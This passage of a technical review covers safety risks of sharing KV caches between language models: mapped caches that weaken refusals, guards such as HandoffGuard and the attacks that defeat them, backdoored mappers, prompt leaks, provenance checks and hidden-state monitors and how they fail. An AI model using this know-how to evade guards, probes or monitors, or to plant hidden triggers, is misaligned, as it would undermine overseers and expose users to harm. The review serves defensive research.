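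Independent work supports the idea that a cache can carry trained behaviour. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained three small models in 12 behaviours, then swapped caches between each trained model and its original. Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly moved with the prompt's cache. The original model showed the habit when it used the trained model's cache, and the trained model largely lost it when it used the original's. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly depended on which model wrote the answer.

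This division explains how a model can lose its caution in a transfer and still do well on many tests of ability, but it may not hold for every kind of training. Loos and Eberle used light training that adds a small set of weights, and the habits depended less on the cache when they trained more heavily. They also tested refusal with a model they had taught to refuse harmless requests, which differs from ordinary safety training.

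### Repairing the mapper or the cache

Baser and colleagues tried three defences, none of which changes the target model. The first adds refusals to the texts used to fit the mapper. On the Qwen pair with an edited source, this reduced the rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to about 32%, still above the native rate of 20.5%. The added refusals came from the same two collections of harmful requests as the test, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit.

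The second is VReparo, which other researchers published in October 2026 for reusing caches between variants of the same model. It applies a fixed correction that brings the stored values closer to the target's own. On the Qwen pair, it lowered the success rate of one jailbreak template from 54.7% to 27.7%, close to the native 26.4%. When the source had been edited, Qwen3-32B still gave harmful answers to between 26.7% and 56.2% of requests, depending on the mapper. In one Llama setting, VReparo also cut the GSM8K score from 42.8% to 5.6%.

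Both methods rely on making the mapped cache look more like an ordinary one. The researchers therefore designed a third defence, HandoffGuard, a small network that adjusts every mapped key and value before the target answers. They trained it against an edited source. For the Ministral pair, it has about 10 million parameters, compared with about a billion for the mapper. On long prompts, it takes 4 to 8% as long as the prefill that the transfer avoids.

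HandoffGuard's training makes the target's answers match those it would give natively. It minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{32} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_t \,\|\, \hat{p}_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ contains the probabilities that the target natively gives to each possible token at position $t$ of its answer, $\hat{p}_t$ contains the probabilities it gives with the corrected cache, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between them and is zero when they are equal. The goal is for the target to refuse what it would have refused and answer what it would have answered.

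The researchers trained a standard version and a stricter one. They also trained the stricter version on inputs they had altered to encourage harmful answers.

| Target | Native | No guard | Standard guard | Stricter guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful answers with an edited source* | | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
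| *Safe requests refused* | | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | Not reported | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | Not reported | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 4.4% | Not reported | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The standard guard brought the rate of harmful answers to within 4.5 points of the native rate with little loss of ability. The stricter guard brought it below the native rate, but partly by refusing too much. On the Llama pair, it made the target reject 87.4% of harmless requests that involved role-play. The researchers recommend the standard version as the default.

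Even the standard version has gaps. On the Llama pair, both guards raised the success rate of one kind of jailbreak template from 29.6% natively to between 45 and 62%. The researchers tested each guard with the edited source they had used to train it and make no claim about other sources. Changing the mapper can also weaken the protection. On the Qwen pair, 33.8% of answers were still harmful when the researchers used the stricter guard with CacheBridge, and 19.6% were after they retrained it for that mapper.

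HandoffGuard did not restore the defence against planted instructions either. The standard guard reduced obedience to them from 29.6% to 10.0%. The stricter one reduced it to zero, but did so by making Meta-SecAlign-8B refuse 94% of the tasks with planted instructions, along with 18% of clean ones. An attacker could then stop the assistant from working on a page by planting an instruction there.

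### The attack that still succeeds

Like Brito and Baquero's filters, HandoffGuard was less effective when the attacker knew the defence. An attacker with a copy of its weights retrained the edited source to get past the stricter guard. The rate of harmful answers reached 73.3 to 87.5% on the three pairs, even though a probe of the target's internal states still classified the requests as harmful. On the Qwen pair, the rate was higher than with the same kind of retraining and no guard.

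The attack depended on having the guard's weights. When the researchers retrained the source without access to the guard, the guard limited the rate of harmful answers to 12.1% on the Qwen pair and 9.2% on the Llama pair. Operators who use HandoffGuard should therefore keep its weights secret. That protection is fragile because many operators might want to share the program, and Baser and colleagues say that the guard can't replace authenticating the source.

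### Leaks, hidden triggers and lost abilities

The paper's appendices describe three further risks. The first is that an observer who obtained a mapped cache could often reconstruct the prompt using the public target model. With the default Qwen mapper, the researchers recovered every private detail, such as names and diagnoses, from 500 made-up records. Luo and colleagues had found that their best attack needed a close relative of the model that computed the cache. A mapper removes this obstacle because it is designed to make the cache resemble one from the target model.

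The second risk is a tampered mapper. Someone who supplies a mapper, or some of the data for fitting it, can build in a hidden trigger that weakens the target's refusals. With ridge and neural-network mappers, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers to between 46.7% and 77.1%, compared with 10.0% to 38.3% for clean mappers. In the default Qwen setting, the tampered mapper appeared safer than a clean one when the trigger was absent, so an operator could prefer it after a safety test. CacheBridge was the hardest to tamper with, because each of its formulas uses few inputs and has little room for a hidden rule.

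The third risk is that abilities erode when a cache passes through several transfers. After six transfers, every chain of models had lost between 28.0 and 92.4 points on GSM8K. A simple test can miss this loss. In one case, the GSM8K score fell from about 91% to 8% after three transfers, while the MMLU score, which only requires the model to pick a letter, stayed at 71.2%.

### How far the results reach

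All the models in the study are open and have 3 to 32 billion parameters, well below the size of leading commercial systems. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed how often they refused. They also relied on automated judges and didn't check a sample of the transferred answers by hand. In the tests of repeated switching, the models generated no text between transfers. In a real conversation each model would add its own words, and the researchers didn't test whether that would restore some caution or reduce it further.

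The study may understate the danger because its untrusted source was an unmodified public download that processed requests normally. An attacker who controls the source could write any numbers into the cache, as in the experiments on dishonest agents.

The quality of mappers will also change. Heo and colleagues' ridge mapper kept only 42% of the target's accuracy on one Ministral pair. Baser and colleagues traced the loss to the handling of positions and got 68.4% on MMLU after correcting it, compared with 72.2% natively. Better mappers could also reproduce refusals more faithfully, but a more accurate translation of an unsafe source's cache may still carry over the source's tendency to comply. In the experiment without a mapper, a perfect copy of an unhardened model's cache removed most of a hardened model's defence.

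Researchers are trying mappers on newer designs. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) tests a ridge mapper between successive versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so that a service could keep its stored caches after an update. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) covers models such as Kimi-Linear-48B, in which 20 layers store one summary of the prompt instead of an entry for every token. Baser and colleagues tested neither design, so their percentages may not apply to them.

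Little is publicly known about who uses mappers. Baser and colleagues point to one company, OneTriangle, that offers mapped prefill as a hosted service and fits mappers to its customers' data. Systems where mappers would be attractive are more common. Coding assistants already let users switch models mid-conversation and delegate tasks to cheaper agents, but they currently usually pass on text, which the receiving model processes itself.

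## 2025 to 2026: Ways to verify where a state came from

Baser and colleagues concluded that their guard can't replace authenticating the source of a cache. But authentication can mean several things, and a receiver might want to verify four separate claims about a loaded state: nobody altered it in transit, a known party sent it, a stated model computed it from a stated input, and its content is safe.

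Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a known partner could send an intact cache that the right model computed from a harmful prompt. The first three claims would hold, but the cache would still be dangerous. Each available method establishes only some of the four claims.

| Method | Unaltered on the way | Known sender | Stated model and input | Safe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
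| Manifest sealed with a secret key | Yes | Yes, while the key stays secret | No, only the sender's word | No |
| Keyed mark hidden in the cache | No, damaging changes passed in tests | Yes, while the key stays secret | No | No |
| Recomputation from the text | Yes | Not needed | Yes | No, but a filter can check the text |
| Comparison within a tolerance | Large changes only | No | Approximately | No |
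| Secure hardware | Yes, inside the protected machines | Identifies the software, not its operator | Only if the software records them | No |
| Signed model file | Covers the model file only | The file's publisher | No | No |
| Encrypted or signed reasoning item | Yes | Yes, the provider itself | The provider's model, not necessarily the input | No |

### The signed manifest

Brito and Baquero added a manifest to their team of specialists after finding that one corrupted cache could ruin the coordinator's answers. The manifest is a short list of facts about a cache. The sender combines it with a secret key to compute a tag:

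$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(m)$$

Here $m$ is the manifest, $k$ is the key and $t$ is the tag. HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The coordinator recomputes the tag, hashes the cache it received, and rejects the cache if either doesn't match.

| Field in the manifest | Alteration it catches |
|---|---|
| Sender | Passing off one specialist's cache as another's |
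| Puzzle and session | Replaying a genuine cache from an earlier puzzle or session |
| Model | Relabelling the cache as another model's |
| Hash of the visible statement | Changing the written statement, or pairing the cache with a different one |
| Description of the tensors | Changing how the receiver interprets the numbers, such as their shape |
| SHA-256 digest of the cache | Changing any of the stored numbers |

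An attacker could edit a field to match an altered cache, but would then need a new tag, which requires the key.

In tests on real tensors, the check accepted the original cache. It rejected versions with one number changed, with numbers multiplied by eight, or with signs reversed, and it rejected caches presented with the wrong session or key. Reversing the signs had not harmed the coordinator's answers, but any alteration changes the digest.

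The researchers also replayed the records of their earlier experiments, and the check accepted all 774 clean caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. However, the earlier experiments had not saved the full caches, so the replay used stored metadata that included whether each cache was clean or altered. The replay therefore mainly confirmed that the software handles manifests correctly. The tests on real tensors are better evidence that the digest works.

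When a check fails, the coordinator can ignore the specialist or use the specialist's written statement instead. On the 65 HiddenBench puzzles, the coordinator solved 22 when it ignored one specialist per puzzle, but only 12 when it used that specialist's statement. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the two options did about equally well, scoring 0.450 and 0.460 respectively, compared with 0.160 when the coordinator used the corrupted cache.

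None of this helps against a dishonest specialist with a valid key. It can compute a harmful cache, enter the cache's true digest and seal the manifest, and every field will be correct. The model field records only what the sender claims. The most damaging attacks in the study came from specialists like this, and Brito and Baquero state that the manifest does not cover them.

The coordinator needs the same key to check the tag, so it could also forge tags. This is acceptable inside one company's system. Separate organisations would do better with a public-key signature, which only the sender can create but anyone can check.

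*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* proposes a simpler check for caches that stay in a server's own memory. The server hashes each block once the model has finished computing it, then again at every reuse. If the two digests differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it. This would catch a random hardware fault, but the hash uses no secret key, so an intruder who can change both the block and its stored digest could make them match.

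### KVMARK: a mark inside the numbers

A manifest travels alongside a cache. Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, instead hide a mark in the keys and values themselves. The operator of a team of agents holds a master secret and derives a separate key from it for each agent. An agent's key determines which 16 of the 128 numbers in each stored key or value carry the mark, and whether the mark raises or lowers each of them:

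$$\tilde{V} = V + \alpha\sigma$$

Here $V$ is the original number, $\alpha$ is the small size of the change and $\sigma$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The operator's checking program multiplies each number it receives by the expected $\sigma$ and averages the results. Suppose two original numbers are both 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.03 and the signs are $+1$ and $-1$. The marked numbers are 0.53 and 0.47. Multiplying by the signs gives 0.53 and −0.47, whose average is 0.03. The original numbers cancel and the mark remains. (In a real cache they cancel only roughly, which is why the program averages over many numbers.)

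The program combines the results for all layers into a score and accepts the cache if the score exceeds 0.01. Beheshti and Xu ran 500 maths problems through a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents, producing 1,500 handoffs. Every handoff scored at least 0.291 with the right key and at most 0.0070 with a wrong one. In the paper's summary, they report this as 1,500 detections without a false positive, meaning that no check with a wrong key passed. In another test on shorter caches, 2 of 500 wrong keys passed. The mark had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy.

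The results for altered caches are much less reassuring. The paper reports that the program detected the mark in all 1,500 handoffs under every blind attack in its main test. By the paper's own rule, a cache passes the check if the program detects the mark, so the program would have accepted all of these altered caches.

One attack cut the agents' accuracy from 92.4% to 1.4% but lowered the average score only from 0.307 to 0.302. A higher threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would also reject legitimate caches, some of which scored as low as 0.291. It would catch some cruder attacks, such as adding strong noise to both keys and values, which lowered the score to 0.036.

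The evidence that the mark can show which layers were tampered with is also limited. When the researchers altered the values in 17 of the 36 layers, the scores fell in exactly those layers. But the drops were small (from 0.363 to 0.329 in one layer), and the researchers found them by comparing the same 500 caches before and after the attack, whereas a receiver would have only the altered version. Beheshti and Xu suggest comparing each layer's score with typical scores from honest caches, but they did not test this.

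KVMARK is better at identifying caches that lack the right mark. When the researchers replayed 500 genuine caches for a different question, only 1 passed if the key also depended on the user's question, compared with all 500 if it didn't.

### Does the mark stop a compromised sender?

Beheshti and Xu say that KVMARK catches the dishonest senders that the manifest misses, because such a sender can't produce a valid mark without the secret key. In their threat model, however, every agent receives its own key to mark its caches. An attacker who takes over an agent can therefore use that agent's key to put a valid mark on a harmful cache.

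The paper addresses this by also checking for earlier agents' marks. Each agent in the chain adds to the cache it received, so the first agent's mark should remain in the final cache. In one test, the second agent discarded its input, made up its own cache and marked it with its own key. The first agent's mark then appeared in only 3 of 500 final caches, compared with all 500 in the normal chain.

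This catches an agent that throws away what it received, but not one that keeps the earlier entries and adds harmful ones. The first agent in a chain has no earlier mark to preserve. According to the paper's limitations section, the scheme doesn't protect against an agent that processes its input, embeds a valid mark and deliberately produces harmful content. KVMARK and the manifest therefore have the same main weakness.

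The mark is also slow to add and check in its present form. For a sequence of only 14 tokens, adding it took about 224 milliseconds and checking it took about 154, and both times grow in proportion to the sequence's length. Faster software could reduce them considerably.

### Computing the state again

The receiver can avoid relying on the sender's honesty by running its own model on the text. This is the strongest check because it tests whether the stated model produces these numbers from the stated input. It would expose a cache that a dishonest sender sealed with a valid key, as well as one that an honest server computed with an attacker's text earlier in the context.

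The drawback is that the receiver must run a full prefill, which took almost seven seconds for a 32,000-token text in Heo and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-32B. A receiver that has done so no longer needs the sender's cache. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) states that full re-execution "erases the offload benefit". The practical use of re-execution is therefore to check samples.

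If the receiver checks a random share $p$ of all caches and the sender alters $n$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If 5% of caches are checked at random and 20 are altered, the chance of catching at least one altered cache is about 64%. If only one is altered, the chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore good at exposing a supplier that cheats regularly to save money, but poor at stopping an attacker who needs to succeed only once, especially if the check happens after the model has answered.

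*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used many outside contributors' computers and checked their results at random. The project rewarded valid work and penalized invalid work, and contributors didn't know which results it would check. Such penalties deter people who want to keep earning, but may not deter someone who wants to cause harm.

Recomputation also requires the full input, which a sender may want to keep private. If a cache includes latent thoughts, text alone doesn't fully record what produced it, so the verifier would have to repeat the sender's hidden steps too. Translated caches and caches altered for privacy won't match a fresh computation even when everyone is honest.

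### Why two honest caches differ

Two computers running the same model on the same text rarely produce identical caches. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

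The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is processing at once, and it varies between chips and programs. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first but can change which token the model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

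A hash can show that a cache is the one the sender sealed, but it usually can't show that the cache matches an independent computation, because even the smallest difference produces a completely different digest.

Some developers design inference so that recomputing a cache gives exactly the same result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* replaces rounded numbers with integers, so that two machines with the same model, settings and schedule compute the same cache bit for bit. The paper leaves the ordinary step-by-step use of that cache during decoding to future work. *Vosti* (2026) presents a serving program designed so that every cached entry equals a fresh computation from the same prefix. The program fixes the model and machine configuration in advance and gives up the automatic tuning that other programs use for speed.

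*EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes between a provider and its checkers by rerunning the request and testing whether the results are identical, so a single differing bit could make an honest provider look dishonest. Exact methods like this suit parties who agree on the same setup, so they don't help a receiver whose partners use different hardware and software.

### Checks that allow for rounding

Other methods accept small differences. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a fingerprint of the model's last hidden states. Once every 32 tokens, it saves the 128 largest numbers, since rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes. A verifier later runs the model on the prompt and answer and compares its numbers with the saved ones.

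The main measure is how many of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part that sets a number's rough size. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28. When the provider secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed. The limit was 38, so the method made no errors in these tests, and it also detected changes of model and numerical precision. But Ong and colleagues chose the limit after examining these counts, so error rates in practice may be higher. They warn that small changes to a prompt would be harder to detect, and did not test compressed KV caches.

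Karvonen and colleagues developed two methods. The first, Token-DiFR, needs only the provider's answer and the random seed used to generate it. The verifier runs the model with the same seed and calculates, for each token,

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t}$$

where $t$ is the token the provider sent, $\hat{t}$ is the one the verifier would have chosen, and $z$ is the verifier's score for a token, including the random part. If the two tokens match, $\delta$ is zero. Honest runs matched on more than 98% of tokens, so many or large mismatches are suspicious.

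The second, Activation-DiFR, compares hidden states. Both sides use the same random matrix $P$ to compress a long hidden state into a few numbers, and the verifier measures the distance

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert$$

where $a$ is the provider's hidden state and $\hat{a}$ the verifier's.

Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR both scored an AUC above 0.999 at detecting a model compressed to 4 bits per number. This AUC covers only results with at most 1% false alarms, and it equals 1 when a test separates honest from faulty runs perfectly. Token-DiFR needed up to 300 tokens to reach this score, while Activation-DiFR needed two.

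In separate tests, the provider left the model unchanged but stored its KV cache at lower precision, which saves memory. Token-DiFR typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect this reliably, while Activation-DiFR needed about 4 tokens on one model and up to 20 on another.

A provider that saves memory in this way changes every request slightly, so evidence builds up across requests, but an attacker might change only one request, and perhaps only a few numbers in it. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that a single altered number in a shared cache could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A small average difference therefore doesn't prove that a cache is harmless, and neither paper measured how much damage an attacker could do within the tolerance.

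These schemes have two further limitations when used to check loaded states. First, the fingerprints describe hidden states, not the cache that the provider sends. A dishonest provider could run the model properly to get a valid fingerprint and then send a different cache, unless the receiver also compares the cache itself. Second, much of the schemes' speed comes from checking a finished answer in one prefill, which is far faster than generating it token by token. When the state being checked is itself the result of a prefill, the verifier has to do as much work as the provider did.

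### Proofs instead of repetition

In theory, a sender could prove mathematically that it ran the right computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains that checking such a proof can take far less work than repeating the computation, and that the sender can keep some of its data secret. But creating the proof is slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take about 23 days to create a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

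Newer systems save time by proving only a sample of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for models of up to 70 billion parameters, the provider first commits to a record of the whole computation and then proves randomly selected parts of it. Errors can remain in the unselected parts, so the method, like other random checks, is weak against a rare, targeted change. The paper also notes that a commitment to a computation doesn't show that the model's output is good.

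### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in memory that the machine's owner can't read or change. They also offer attestation, in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A receiver on another network can check this signature before accepting anything from the machine.

Attestation could verify part of what the manifest alone can't. If the protected program computes the cache, hashes the text and the model's weights, and seals the manifest with a key that exists only in protected memory, the machine's owner could no longer seal a cache they made themselves. But the attested program has to do all of this itself, because a measurement of the software at launch doesn't show which prompt it later processed.

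The protection depends on the GPU generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, protects both. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), KV caches on Blackwell stay protected throughout their use.

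*EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on an H200 was large for short inputs and small batches but shrank as the GPU had more computing to do, because most of the delay comes from moving data in and out. Google Cloud already offers the technology on H100 machines, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building confidential services for language models. It describes this hardware as the most practical option for private inference, since purely cryptographic methods are too slow for a conversation.

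Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved software has a flaw like those in vLLM, an attacker could exploit it after launch without changing the measurement. Even an unmodified server could produce and seal a cache poisoned by another user's text if it reuses passages regardless of context.

### Signed models and returned reasoning

Signing is already used for two related kinds of data, the first of which is model files. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can check that the files match the ones the publisher signed.

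An operator who accepted only the original developer's signature would detect a swapped-in copy of the model with its refusals removed. But whoever edited the copy can publish it under their own signature, and a signed file doesn't show which model a remote company runs. A malicious author can also sign a steering vector.

The second is the reasoning that commercial services return to their customers. Since 2025, OpenAI's API has been able to return a model's reasoning as an encrypted item, and Anthropic's has attached signatures to blocks of reasoning. The customer's program stores this reasoning and sends it back with a later request. The provider verifies it before the model uses it, so customers cannot rewrite the model's earlier reasoning unnoticed.

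These items hold the model's reasoning as tokens, not a KV cache, so the model can compute its own internal state from them. This is also simpler than a latent handoff between companies, because the provider only has to recognise something it issued.

### No standard for caches

KV caches have no established standard of this kind. A general signing tool could sign a cache saved as a file, but two organisations would still have to agree on what the signature covers, such as the model version, the exact input and the text that came before it.

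The closest proposal is the "KV provenance contract" in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, which sets rules for the labels that services use to find stored caches. Let $K(x, c)$ be the cache of text $x$ under configuration $c$, and $L(x, c)$ its label. The first rule is

$$K(x, c_1) \neq K(x, c_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(x, c_1) \neq L(x, c_2).$$

If two configurations produce different caches for the same text, the caches must have different labels. The labels must also differ whenever two users aren't allowed to share caches.

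Breaking these rules can reduce a model's accuracy or expose users' prompts. A model's accuracy at classifying short reviews fell from 94% to 64% when it used one adapter but loaded caches it had computed with another. When the shared store ignored the secret salts that separate tenants, an observer could use response times to pick out another user's prompt from 100 candidates with 93% accuracy.

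The researchers' fix expands the label to include the adapter, the weights' version and precision, the cache's number format and the salt. It prevented every mix-up they tested and changed the loading time by at most 0.34 milliseconds. It needs more storage, because the service can no longer reuse one configuration's cache for another. In one test, storing the same texts for four configurations took 856 megabytes instead of 214.

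The label has to depend on the files' contents rather than their names. SGLang already included an adapter's name and location in its labels, but when the researchers replaced the adapter's file without renaming it, the server still loaded the old adapter's cache.

The contract prevents programs from mixing up one another's caches by accident, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who writes a harmful cache to the store. The label depends on the text and the declared configuration, and the attacker can give both correctly.

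## 2025 to December 2026: What monitors can see of a loaded state

Provenance checks can show where a state came from, but not whether its content is safe. Input monitors are meant to judge the content, and many of them are text filters. When a model loads a state, a text filter cannot check everything the model uses, and what it misses depends on how the state was produced.

| Case | What a text filter can check | What it misses |
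|---|---|---|
| No text exists, as with a customer's embeddings or an agent's latent thoughts | Nothing, or a text field that the model never uses | The whole input |
| Text exists, but someone altered the state | The genuine text | The alteration and its effect on the answer |
| The model processed the text in another context | The passage and the rest of the current prompt | The influence of the text that used to come before the passage |
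| The lookup returned another input's state | The current request | The input whose state the model actually used |
| Another model did the reading | The complete, correct text | The loss of defences that depend on the answering model reading the text itself |

Running the filter earlier, when a model computes the state, would help in some of these cases, including poisoned passages. It wouldn't help with embeddings that didn't come from text, or with changes made after the check.

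Even if a text filter judges a prompt correctly, the system can be less safe when a source model reads the prompt and a target model answers from the mapped cache. Operators usually count on the answering model to refuse harmful requests that get past the filter. Baser and colleagues point out that a text filter can inspect the prompt before the source model processes it, but can't detect whether the mapped cache will still make the target model refuse.

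### Monitors that read hidden states

A probe examines a model's hidden states instead of its text. Developers train it on hidden states from prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. A simple probe gives a prompt the score

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ at one layer, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. The monitor raises an alarm if $s$ is above a chosen threshold.

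Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the research behind these probes, tested how well probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble legitimate questions from people who defend computer systems.

Averaging over all tokens works badly on long prompts. Suppose the ten tokens of a harmful request contribute 10 each, all other tokens contribute 0, and $b$ is 0. The score is 5 in a prompt of 20 tokens, but only 0.01 in a prompt of 10,000. The team's preferred probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which would be 10 in both prompts. (It also gives some tokens more weight than others.)

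The table compares the simple probe and the preferred one with two language models that received the same prompts and instructions for classifying them.

| Monitor | Ordinary short requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
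| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the preferred probe did slightly worse than the two language models, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The monitored model has already computed the hidden states to answer the request, so the probe adds only a small calculation.

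Combining the two kinds of monitor gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A combination of this kind cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had also recommended probes as a first filter. In its tests, adding them typically gave the same performance for a half to a third of the cost.

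These figures come from prepared test sets, not live traffic. The probe still missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content. If the harmful and harmless examples also differ in length or style, the probe may have learned that difference instead. The paper adds that monitors can become outdated when developers update the model.

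### Asking the model about its own conversation

Anthropic runs a monitor that works directly from the KV cache. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the case, with a one-sentence explanation.

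The conversation is already in the cache, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It falsely flagged 1% of the other conversations. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

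The first two figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show what share of all misuse the method finds. A 1% false alarm rate can also create a lot of work. If 1,000 in a million conversations are harmful by the classifier's standard, the method would flag 780 of them and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. This is one reason to treat the method as an additional layer of defence, as Anthropic does.

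### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what its developers trained it to detect. A tool that describes hidden states in words could also reveal things nobody thought to look for.

Anthropic researchers built such a tool, which they call a natural language autoencoder. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, it consists of two language models. The first, $V$, turns a hidden state $h$ into a written description. The second, $R$, tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making

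$$R(V(h)) \approx h,$$

which is possible only if the description preserves much of the information in $h$.

The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. On a test that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool did better than agents using other methods.

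The training rewards accurate reconstruction but not accurate explanation, so a description could help $R$ recover the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

The Jacobian lens, a simpler tool, uses one linear formula per layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented a version in *Circuits Updates* that sorts hidden states into groups and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. They describe work of this kind as preliminary.

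Anthropic's interest in tools that translate a model's internal activity into text comes partly from doubts about written reasoning. Lindsey (3 December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

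### Do these monitors work on states from elsewhere?

The first difficulty is that the hidden states may not exist on the receiver's machine. A server that loads a KV cache skips the computation that would have produced them. It has keys and values for the earlier tokens, but a probe such as Gemini's uses the hidden states. Embeddings and steering vectors don't cause this problem, because the model still passes every token through its layers.

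The receiver of a cache has three options. It can ask the sender to run the probe and pass on the score, but a dishonest sender can report any score. It can train a new monitor on keys and values, as in the experiments on tampered caches, where filters worked against simple attacks but failed against attackers who knew about them. Or it can run a probe on the tokens that its own model processes after loading the cache, whose hidden states show some of the cache's effects.

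The second difficulty is that a loaded state may be unlike anything in the probe's training data. In Kramár and colleagues' main tests, one probe design trained on short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks, even though Gemini had processed all the text itself. Training on long prompts cut this to 1.3% but took 22 times the resources. An operator could similarly train a probe on mapped caches, but would probably need examples from every source model and mapper in use.

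Readings by Baser and colleagues show how an outside source can affect a probe. For each target model, the probe measured how strongly the hidden state at the last prompt token pointed along the refusal direction. In a transfer, the target processes this token itself and gets everything before it from the mapped cache. A reading of 1 is the model's average on the harmful prompts used to calibrate the probe, and 0 is its average on harmless ones.

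| Target | Native | Edited source | Edited source, with guard | Source retrained against the guard, with guard | Harmful answers in the retrained case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 75.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 73.3% |

The guard is the stricter version of HandoffGuard, the network that corrects mapped caches. Without it, a source model that no longer refused harmful requests lowered the probe's reading, although the requests were just as harmful. The average reading for these requests would have been too low to trigger an alarm set at 0.5. The probe would then fail together with the model's own refusals, because both depend on the same loaded cache.

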